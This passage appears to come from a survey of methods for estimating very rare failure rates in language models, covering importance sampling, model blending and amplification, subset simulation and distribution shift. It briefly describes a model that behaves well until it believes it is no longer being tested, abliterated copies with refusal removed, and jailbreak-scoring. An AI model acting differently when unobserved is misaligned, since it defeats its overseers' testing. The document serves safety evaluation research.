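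Yang and colleagues did not compare their method directly with Angell and colleagues' because the latter needs examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is very rare. They did use their own training procedure to learn a steering vector instead of new weights. That version lost more of its advantage as the required accuracy increased, which suggests that simple steering may be too crude for precise estimates.

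### When the rare thing is the input

Work on estimating these probabilities in language models began with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. Their models always pick the most probable token, so only the input is random.

The researchers used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find many of these tokens. They got reference values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would still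 appear only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens could easily be wrong by half.

Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that seem to favour the target, treating each position separately. The other moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that favour the target only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

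Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any such inputs. The better of their two versions takes the activations from just before the model chooses its output, for many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies in a direction that favours the target token. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 inputs this makes about 4 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

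Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case where any search would fail. In their example, a model computes SHA-256, a standard function designed to scramble its input so that finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible. It would still be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

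The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is interested in such cases because a model might behave well until it sees convincing evidence that it is no longer being tested. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests defining a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive after release. Testers would then estimate how likely the model is to act catastrophically on an input drawn from that distribution. If the estimate were a smooth function of the model's weights, they could also train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Activation extrapolation could be a way to reduce failures that nobody can trigger.

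Later work found problems with both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts of the activations aren't really independent. The paper's own method, which works through the activations in stages, was less biased. The best method depended on the scoring, and activation extrapolation's overestimates became an advantage when the score penalized underestimates heavily. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues that estimates rare events without any sampling, though only in networks with random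 weights.

These methods are hard to apply to real users because testers need to know an input's exact probability to weight it, and nobody knows the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular message. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by drawing each token of the input independently, and they suggest using another language model to generate more realistic inputs. The weights would then be exact for the inputs that model generates, but not necessarily for what real users write.

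### Choosing which prompts deserve more answers

Testers who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies can't use any of these methods, but they can choose how many times to sample each prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. They drew five answers to each prompt from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and later a separate set of 150.

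Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but too few to identify the dangerous prompts. Qwen's estimated rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But a prompt with five clean answers could still have an elicitation probability of 45%. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in Qwen's first five answers, 790 produced a failure in the next 150. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts did.

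Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank the apparently safe prompts, using their wording and the results from the first five answers to other prompts. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% expected from a random tenth. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by how closely they resembled ones that had already failed, did nearly as well. For Qwen, it found 2.4 times as many failing prompts as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the trained program.

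The grader agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 answers, and the reviewer rejected about a fifth of the failures it flagged in that sample. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be false alarms, since a single flag in 150 answers was enough to count. Most of the hidden failures also ranked outside the top tenth, so a low rank doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

A ranking like this helps testers find failures but can't give them a failure rate. If they test only the top tenth, the other prompts have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. They could instead give every prompt some chance of selection, and suspicious prompts a higher one, then divide each result by that prompt's chance. This is importance sampling over a fixed list of prompts, and it doesn't require knowing how often real users would send each prompt.

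### Access, and checking a very small estimate

The table shows what testers need for each method and the rarest failures for which researchers have compared it with a reference.

| Method | What testers need | Rarest failures checked |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, and examples of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights, computing power for training, and a surrogate for the failure | 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
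| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The model's weights, and the exact probability of each input | 1 in a billion, with a noisy reference |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | The model's activations on random inputs | 1 in a billion, with a noisy reference |
| Ranking prompts (Broadwater and Broadwater) | Only the model's replies | About 1 in 150 answers |

Outside auditors rarely have the weights of a leading commercial model, so only its developer could use the first four. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a reply.

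Confirming a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion samples, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. Yang and colleagues didn't need to do this for single tokens because they could get the true rate from the model's token probabilities, but there is no similar shortcut for a failure such as deleting a customer's data. Testers can check a method on more common failures and hope that it works equally well on rarer ones. They can also build several proposal models and compare the estimates, though all of the models may miss the same kind of failure.

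High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. The estimate can't be negative, and over many runs it averages no more than the true rate, provided the grader raises no false alarms. At most 5% of runs can therefore give an estimate 20 or more times too high, since otherwise the average would exceed the true rate. If testers estimate a rate of one in a million, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in 20 million. But the estimate can be too low by any factor, because the proposal model may have missed the most common way of failing. Unless testers assume that it missed nothing, they still need direct samples and the rule of three for an upper limit, however small the estimate from the proposal model.

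## Extrapolating from less safe versions of the same model

A developer preparing to release a model usually also has less safe versions of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A failure that is too rare to measure in the release version may be common in one of these. Testers can measure the failure rate in the versions where it is high, work out how it falls as the model becomes safer, and extend that trend to the release version. This approach uses versions that already exist, whereas Yang and colleagues have to train a model to fail. Unlike the trend that Jones and colleagues extend, this one runs across versions of the model while the query stays the same.

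### Blending two models

To find a trend, testers need models that lie between the two versions, and they can make these without any training. A model's next-token probabilities come from scores, one for each possible token. If both versions use the same tokens, testers can average their scores at every step. With a weight of w on the safer version, a token's blended score is

w × (score from the safer version) + (1 − w) × (score from the less safe version).

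Suppose a model complies with a harmful request if the first word of its response is "Sure" and refuses otherwise. The less safe version starts with "Sure" 90% of the time, and the safer version does so 0.01% of the time.

| Weight on the safer version | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.01% |

Each step in the table divides the odds of "Sure" by about 17. When "Sure" is rare, its odds and its probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line. Extending a line through the rates at 0.5 and 0.75 gives 0.0103% at 1, which is almost exactly right. At high rates the line bends because no probability can exceed 100%, an effect called saturation, so extending a line through the rates at 0 and 0.25 gives 1.9%, nearly 190 times too high.

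Most real failures depend on many tokens, so the line need not be straight. Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri found that it was roughly straight in practice, as long as failures weren't too common. They used this finding to build a four-step method called Logit Path Extrapolation (a logit is a token's score).

1. Start with w at 0.95 and lower it by 0.05 at a time, drawing ten answers from each blend, until at least half of them fail.
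2. Work back towards 1, drawing up to 100 answers from each blend, and stop at the first blend with no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate.
4. Extend the line to w = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests, counting compliance as a failure. The less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, whose weights had been edited to remove the direction associated with refusing. They took the requests that produced no failures in 100 answers and separated those that produced at least one in 100,000 from those that produced none. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers.

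This result shows how well the method ranks requests, but not how accurate the estimated rates are, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Some requests may also be in the wrong group, since a single false alarm in 100,000 answers was enough to misplace a safe one. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the abliterated copy as the proposal model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues apply to theirs.

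Abliteration changes more than refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated copies predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. The copies predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. Gemma's copy was slightly less confident than its original, and Qwen's was more confident. These side effects disappear at w = 1, where the blend is the original model, but they could make the trend curve before that point.

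### Amplifying what training changed

In the secret-token example, Qwen3-8B rarely wrote an insecure comparison even before its extra security training. Blending the versions from before and after that training would only produce models that rarely fail. In Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), Reichherzer and colleagues therefore extrapolate beyond the earlier version, in the opposite direction to the training.

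For each possible next token u, let d(u) be the logarithm of its probability before training minus the logarithm of its probability after. Tokens that the training discouraged have a positive d. The amplified model's probabilities are given by

log p(u) = log p_before(u) + a × d(u) − c,

where c makes them add up to 1. With a at −1, this is the trained model, and with a at 0 it is the untrained one. With a at 4.5, it is the untrained model with the effect of the training subtracted another four and a half times.

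Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* had used this kind of amplification in 2025 to find rare failures. In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 times, and amplification raised this to once in 30. Goodfire warns that amplification can't measure how common a failure is, because it is meant to make failures more common. ALE adds a way to estimate the real rate from the amplified one.

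### Choosing where to measure

Testers have to choose a value for a. If it is too low, they will see few failures, and if it is too high, the failure rate will be close to its maximum. Logit Path Extrapolation finds a suitable range by grading answers from many blends. ALE finds one without grading any answers, by measuring how far the amplified model has moved from the untrained one.

Testers measure how much the amplified model differs from the untrained one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. To estimate D, they draw answers from the amplified model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the untrained one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. They typically draw 128 answers at each of a dozen or more values of a.

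Suppose amplification changed only how often the model failed, and not the wording of its failures or its safe answers. If q is the failure rate of the untrained model and P is that of the amplified one, then

D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

Once every answer fails, P is 1 and D stops rising at −log q. If D levelled off at 9.2, for example, the untrained model's failure rate, q, would be one in 10,000.

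In practice, amplification also changes how the failures are worded. This raises the plateau and makes q look too small, so Reichherzer and colleagues use q only to convert D into a rough curve of failure rates, not as an estimate of the failure rate itself. They then look for three consecutive steps over which the logarithm of this rough rate rises at a nearly constant slope. If several stretches qualify, they take the one with the highest values of a and measure at its upper end. In the secret-token example, this gave a = 4.5.

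### A rate and a slope from the same failures

The testers draw 1,024 new answers at the chosen value of a and grade them. In the example, 124 failed, a rate of 12.1%. To extend a line from this point, they also need the line's slope. They could get it by measuring the rate at other values of a, but ALE instead calculates it from the 124 failures.

This is possible because the formula for the amplified model gives the exact probability of any answer at any value of a. For each failed answer, testers can calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability rises as a increases. Call this g. It is the sum, over the answer's tokens, of

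d(the token written) − the average d of the tokens the amplified model could have written there.

The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average g of those answers, weighted by their probability. Sampling already draws likelier answers more often, so the testers can estimate the slope with a plain average of g over the failures they drew.

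If P* is the failure rate at the chosen value a*, and s is the slope, the estimated rate at any other value b is

P(b) = P* × e^((b − a*) × s).

Suppose the average g of the 124 failures is 1.6. The estimate for the untrained model is 0.121 × e^(−4.5 × 1.6), or about one in 11,000. The trained model is one unit further away, so its estimate is 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about one in 55,000. Training would have made the failure about five times rarer.

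Extrapolating this far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. If the true slope were 10% lower, the trained model's failure rate would be about 2.4 times higher than the estimate.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates. Twenty-nine came from one-line expressions like the token comparison, and 12 came from whole functions in CWEval, a public test of code security. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of the 41, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000.

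Each use of ALE needed 1,024 graded answers. For the one-line expressions, the scan took another 2,600 or so answers on average, which didn't need grading. Directly sampling and grading 1,024 answers for each of 49 failure rates found no failures for 30 of them. Calculating the slope from a single batch was also more accurate than fitting a line to several. Line fitting, with the same number of graded answers spread over four values of a, had a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same failures.

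Importance sampling was slightly more accurate than ALE on the one-line expressions, but it needed about four times as many graded answers to choose its proposal model. On whole functions, it sometimes failed badly. For one encryption task, none of the trained model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 60, while ALE's estimate was only 31% too high. Because ALE extrapolates from a trend, it can be accurate even when the sample lacks the trained model's failing programs, provided they follow the same trend.

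Direct sampling had found at least five failures for each of the 41 failure rates, so they can't show how ALE performs on anything rarer. The experiments also used only one small model and fixed prompts. The one-line answers were at most 48 tokens long, and the functions were typically about 50. In longer answers, more of the change in D comes from wording unrelated to the failure, so the scan could choose the wrong place to measure.

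### When the line bends

Measuring too close to saturation makes estimates too high. When the team moved the measurement up by one unit of a, only six of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. Moving it down by two units put 29 of 31 within that range, though ALE could not produce an estimate for the other four. In another CWEval task, 68% of the amplified answers failed, and the estimates for the two versions of the model were 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the answers fail. The team added this rule after collecting the direct counts for that task, and left the task out of the 41.

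A slight bend can also distort the estimate. If the slope changes by a constant k per unit of a, the error in the logarithm of the estimate is k/2 times the square of the distance extrapolated. Over 5.5 units, a k of 0.05 makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.1. Testers can estimate the bend at the point where they measure, but not along the rest of the path.

A stricter version of ALE gives an estimate only if the scan finds both a plateau and a very straight stretch. It accepted 16 of 23 cases. In a new run, 35 failure rates had enough direct failures to check. The stricter version gave estimates for 30 of them, all within a factor of three. The scan therefore seems good at detecting saturation, but it can't detect a failure that is too rare to affect the amplified model's answers much.

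Suppose the model also leaks a secret token to a log file once in 10,000 answers at every value of a, a failure the training didn't address. The 1,024 amplified answers have only about a 10% chance of including such a leak, so testers will probably see only insecure comparisons and estimate the trained model's total failure rate at one in 55,000. The true rate is about one in 8,500. Training has made insecure comparisons so rare that log-file leaks account for most failures.

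When a failure has several forms and the rate of each follows a different straight line, the total failure rate bends upwards. The forms that training suppressed least make up most of the failures in safer versions of the model, so a line fitted to less safe versions, where other forms dominate, predicts too low a rate.

Something similar happened in a CWEval task on converting a file from the YAML format. An insecure program could let a malicious file run code, so the team trained the model to use a safe loading function. For the most heavily trained version they tested, ALE's estimate was about eight times too low. All eight failures in the direct count used the safe function but didn't handle the error raised by a malicious file. They failed the benchmark's security test, but this didn't show that an attacker could run code. Training had changed the typical failure, and the remaining failures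 may not have been the kind anyone was worried about.

### Failures that training left alone or created

If safety training had no effect on a failure, reversing the training won't make the failure more common. Testers using ALE will then find fewer than two failures or a slope that isn't positive, and ALE gives no estimate in either case. They will know that they need another method, but they will have no new information about the failure rate.

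Training can also create a failure, so an earlier version of a model can look safer than the one the developer plans to release. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose central claims the models were likely to consider false. An early version of Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without warning the reader in 6.2% of its summaries on safety-related topics. This rose to 46.9% after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the safety examples from a smaller model's training made its summaries of such documents 7.5 percentage points more faithful after preference training, so these examples seem to be part of the cause. The documents were artificial reports in an authoritative style. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models real social media posts containing health misinformation,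 only two of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without warning the reader.

For a rare failure of this kind, testers can amplify the effect of training instead of reversing it. Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by asking it to say something hurtful about a birthday party. Before its last stage of training, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. After that stage, it complied about once in 100 attempts. When the stage was 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but it complied once in 25 when Goodfire amplified the change so far 20-fold. The developer could therefore have discovered the problem early in that stage, although the amplified rate was four times the final one.

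ALE can follow the same path if testers reverse the sign of d. Reichherzer and colleagues did this with three versions of Qwen3-8B they had deliberately trained to write insecure code. The failure rate rose with D much as it did for versions trained to write secure code. However, all 41 estimates they checked come from security training, so ALE's accuracy on failures that training creates is still unknown. Testers who don't know whether training made a failure more or less common would have to scan in both directions.

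## Reaching rare failures through intermediate steps

Splitting can estimate a tiny failure rate without an altered model or an earlier version of it. Testers choose a series of milestones on the way to the failure, measure how often the model gets from each one to the next, and multiply the results. If every failure F has to pass through the milestones F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₘ, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ),

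where P(F₂ | F₁) is the share of cases reaching F₁ that also reach F₂. Each factor can be large enough to measure with a small sample, even when the product is tiny.

Subset simulation is a form of splitting that chooses its milestones during the run. Engineers have used it for more than 20 years to estimate how likely structures are to fail. Testers might start with 100 random samples, score each one for how close it comes to failure, and keep the ten with the highest scores. They then make small random changes to those ten until they have 100 samples again. If a change takes a sample below the lowest of the ten scores, they reject the change and count the unchanged sample again. The new set of 100 represents the worst tenth of all possible samples, so its top ten represent the worst hundredth.

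Suppose the testers take five of these one-in-ten steps, and 40 of the final 100 samples are failures. The estimated failure rate is

0.1⁵ × 40/100 = 0.000004,

or four in a million. The first set takes 100 samples and each later set takes 90 new ones, which makes 550 in all. Direct sampling would need 10 million samples, on average, to find 40 failures.

These 40 failures are much weaker evidence than 40 independent ones, because each of the five earlier steps adds sampling error. Even if the samples within each step were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 70%. Direct sampling would need about 540,000 samples to be as accurate. In practice, the method saves fewer samples than this comparison suggests, because the altered samples resemble the ones they came from.

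### Finding prompts that cause runaway answers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses subset simulation to study extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. Nobody knows how likely a real user is to send a given prompt, so RareTrap first defines an artificial distribution of prompts.

1. The software draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the numbers by which a small second model represents each token.
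2. It makes 1,000 prompts in this way, sends them to the model under test and scores the answers for severity.
3. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe answers.
4. It nudges the random numbers behind each of these prompts nine times in succession, and rejects any change that makes the answer less severe than the mildest of the 100.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target severity, then multiplies the shares.

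For length, the score is the number of tokens and the target is usually 20,000. For repetition, the score is 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄ and the target is 0.99. D₂ is the number of different two-token sequences in the answer divided by the total number of two-token sequences, and D₃ and D₄ are the same ratio for three-token and four-token sequences.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

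The researchers tested ten open-weight models for both behaviours, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only for length. The table gives some of the results for one distribution of prompts.

| Model | Answers of at least 20,000 tokens | Highly repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | Not tested |
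| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | Not tested |

Many of these behaviours weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 answers reached the target, so the method never had to split. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

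The researchers describe the results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models. The percentages don't estimate how often these models' answers run on in real use, because the prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several writing systems. Using a different second model changes the prompts and therefore the results. For Qwen3.8-27B, it cut the rate of highly repetitive answers from 5.0% to 0.09%. A safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which may explain part of Claude's low rate.

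In all four cases where RareTrap was compared with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs was within the direct sample's 95% confidence interval. The lowest estimate was about one in 4,300, and the researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

Tied scores can also make the estimate too low. If 30% of answers score at or above the cut-off because many of them have the same length, the method still multiplies the estimate by 0.1 instead of 0.3. In one extra test of Qwen3-14B, the cut-off stayed at 275 tokens for two steps in a row, and the researchers gave no probability for that run.

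### Copying promising partial answers

Splitting can also work on a single prompt, with partly written answers as the milestones. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble sampling, which scientists first used to simulate how proteins bind together.

1. The model begins a fixed number of answers, all with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. After a few tokens, the software pauses the model and sorts the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
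3. It gives each group about the same number of answers by copying some from small groups and dropping some from large ones. The answers in a group divide its total weight equally.
4. The model writes a few more tokens, and the software sorts and copies again, until the answers are complete.
5. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

Suppose 95 of 100 partial answers look ordinary and five look suspicious. The software runs 50 continuations from each group, so each ordinary continuation has a weight of 0.019 and each suspicious one a weight of 0.001. If ten of the suspicious continuations fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

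The original model writes every token, so the average over many runs is correct however the software sorts the answers, but sorting badly makes individual runs less accurate. Liu and colleagues measured this on the story opening that their very small model continues with highly toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. When the software sorted by how toxic the story was so far, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, so it needed about 2.6 times as many samples for the same accuracy. When the software assigned groups at random, the method was 0.18 times as efficient.

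The first few words of a story are rarely toxic, even if the story is about to become toxic, so an early toxicity score helps little. Liu and colleagues did better by sorting stories by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later. The three versions they highlight were between 1.01 and 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Even the best version had a typical error of about 1.6 times the true rate, with 14,336 samples per run.

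On the harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B that were also used to test steering, the estimates from the version that used activations were on average 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hate and harassment, and 26% too high for illegal goods. These errors were much smaller than those from steering, but the failures weren't very rare. Their true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so direct sampling would have found roughly three to 39 failures in 1,024 answers, the number used for each estimate. For the two more common kinds of failure, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would have.

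Weighted Ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when testers change their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity and reused the old samples, the versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations gave estimates within 3% of the rate from direct sampling, while estimates from steering were further off.

Yang and colleagues had less success with a related method, which looks two tokens ahead and copies the partial answers most likely to produce a chosen token. For ten tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a million, the method was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. The repeated copying left too many answers with the same few openings.

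### Rewriting finished answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with a complete answer, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. If the new version has a higher score, they keep it. If its score is lower by d, they keep it with probability e^(−bd) and otherwise go back to the old version. Repeating this many times gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before it.

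After enough steps, the chain produces each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(bs), where s is the answer's score. A larger b therefore makes high scores more common. Dorman and colleagues raise b gradually, then combine the samples from every value of b and reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its text would be very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, the chains reached far rarer scores than direct sampling could with the same number. The hardest text was unsophisticated. One story had a character called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The researchers had no independent check on their estimates for the rarest scores. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of those estimates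 by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues later tested the method on five events whose probabilities they had verified. In each event, a particular token appeared in a ten-token continuation by GPT-2 Small. They scored each continuation by the target token's average log-probability and used 128,000 continuations for each estimate.

| True probability | Estimate from the chains |
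|---|---|
| 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 1 in 560,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 8.5 million | 0 |
| 1 in 69 million | 0 |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens, which all had probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues warn that chains can pass the standard check for whether they have run long enough and still find no failures. A tester who relied on that check could mistake the lack of failures for evidence of safety.

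The comparison may understate how well the method works, since Yang and colleagues were promoting a method of their own and used the same values of b for every token. Those values hardly changed what the model wrote. The most common of the five tokens appeared in 0.10% of the continuations, compared with 0.06% in ordinary output. Testers might find the rarer tokens with larger values, but they would have to know to try them.

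### A score that rises before the failure

These methods reduce the number of samples needed only if testers have a score that rises as a failure approaches. Length is a good score for runaway answers, because an answer can't reach 20,000 tokens without first passing 8,000. But Yang and colleagues point out that it may be clear whether an agent deleted important data even when no natural score measures its progress towards doing so. If every run scores 0 until the deletion, the "worst" tenth is a random tenth, and splitting has no advantage over direct sampling.

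The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. To calculate it exactly, testers would have to add up the probabilities of all harmful continuations, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of only ten tokens. At the start of a run, this score equals the failure rate, so testers who could calculate it wouldn't need splitting.

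Dorman and colleagues suggest that experts or trained models could supply "smoothly varying proxies" instead. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, built one from examples of jailbreaks. They took the activations of Llama Guard, a model that checks conversations for unsafe content, and scored each conversation by how closely its activations resembled those for known jailbreaks. Subset simulation then estimates how often conversations get a high score. Since some high-scoring conversations are harmless and some jailbreaks score low, they correct the result:

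failure rate = share with a high score × precision / sensitivity.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 scores high, 20% of those are real jailbreaks (the score's precision), and 80% of all real jailbreaks score high (its sensitivity). The failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.2/0.8, or one in 4,000.

When at least one user in 1,000 was trying to break the model, the corrected estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, though the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The correction requires enough labelled jailbreaks to measure precision and sensitivity. If nobody has yet seen a failure, testers have no examples they can use to learn the score or calculate the correction.

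A score can also lead testers away from the most common kind of failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) note in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when a system can fail in several ways, the samples can get trapped in one region and make the estimate inaccurate. Suppose most of a coding agent's harmful deletions come from one mistyped path in an otherwise tidy run, and a few come from long, confused runs. If testers score runs by how confused they are, they will discard most of the tidy runs at the first step. Their estimate will cover little more than the confused runs, however many samples they take afterwards.

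Some agent failures have natural milestones. Suppose an agent can delete a company's main database only by finding a password, connecting to the database and then issuing the command. If it finds the password in one run in 100, connects in one in 50 of those runs and deletes the data in one in 200 of the runs that connect, the failure rate is one in a million. Testers could save the runs in which it finds the password and restart each many times from that point. They would first have to make sure that the agent can't reach the data any other way, because multiplying these three rates leaves out deletions that bypass a milestone.

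Restarting an agent from a milestone is also harder than continuing a partial answer, because each restart needs its own copy of everything the agent can change, as it was at that point. A tool simulator like OpenAI's could avoid much of this work, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

Milestones help little if the agent already has the password and connects to the database every day. The first two probabilities are then close to 1, and nearly all the rarity is in the last step, when the agent writes the wrong command. A developer with access to token probabilities could score each run by the likelihood of a delete command, a surrogate like the one Yang and colleagues suggest, but the score would have to cover every command or script that could destroy the data. Outside auditors who see only the agent's actions can't calculate such a score, so for a sudden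 failure like this, splitting would work no better for them than direct sampling.

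## When conditions after release differ from the tests

A failure rate can be accurate during testing and wrong after release even if the model stays the same, because it is an average over the inputs that the model receives. If inputs of type i make up a share sᵢ of all interactions and fail at a rate rᵢ, the overall failure rate is

s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Testers measure this sum with the shares that hold during the test, and those shares can change.

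Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests of one unusual type, and one in 10 million requests is of that type. These failures add 10⁻⁸ to the overall failure rate, or about 25 failures a day at 2.5 billion requests a day. If the type grows to one in 10,000 requests, it adds 10⁻⁵, or 25,000 failures a day, even though the model still fails on 10% of them.

If a test of 3 million interactions from the original traffic had found no failures, it would have given an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. That bound was correct at the time, but the new failure rate is at least ten times higher. The test would have had a 74% chance of containing no requests of the unusual type.

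Small changes in traffic matter much more for rare failures than for common ones. If one interaction in 10,000 changes and the rest stay the same, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A rate of 5% would become at most 5.01%, a barely noticeable increase. In the example, a change of the same size multiplied the type's contribution by 1,000. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives this sensitivity as the main reason for studying probabilities too small to observe.

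Testers can allow for a change in traffic if they can put an upper bound on its size. If no type of input becomes more than c times as common, and the failure rate within each type stays the same, the overall rate can't rise by more than a factor of c. With c at 10, an upper bound of one in a million becomes one in 100,000. Testers who have measured the failure rate of each type separately can also recalculate the overall rate using each type's new share of traffic. Neither approach works for a type that was absent from the test, because its share has grown from zero and nobody has measured its failure rate.

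### The same request in other words

A type of input can be as narrow as one way of phrasing a question. The paraphrases in Angell and colleagues' forecasts contained no tricks, but some were far more likely than the original questions to elicit harmful answers. The table gives the estimated elicitation probabilities for a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender.

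| Model | Original question | Most dangerous of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

For Phi-4, asking how to "belittle" someone instead of how to make them "feel inferior" raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million. The most dangerous paraphrase differed for each of the three models, so testers can't assume that the worst wording for one is the worst for another.

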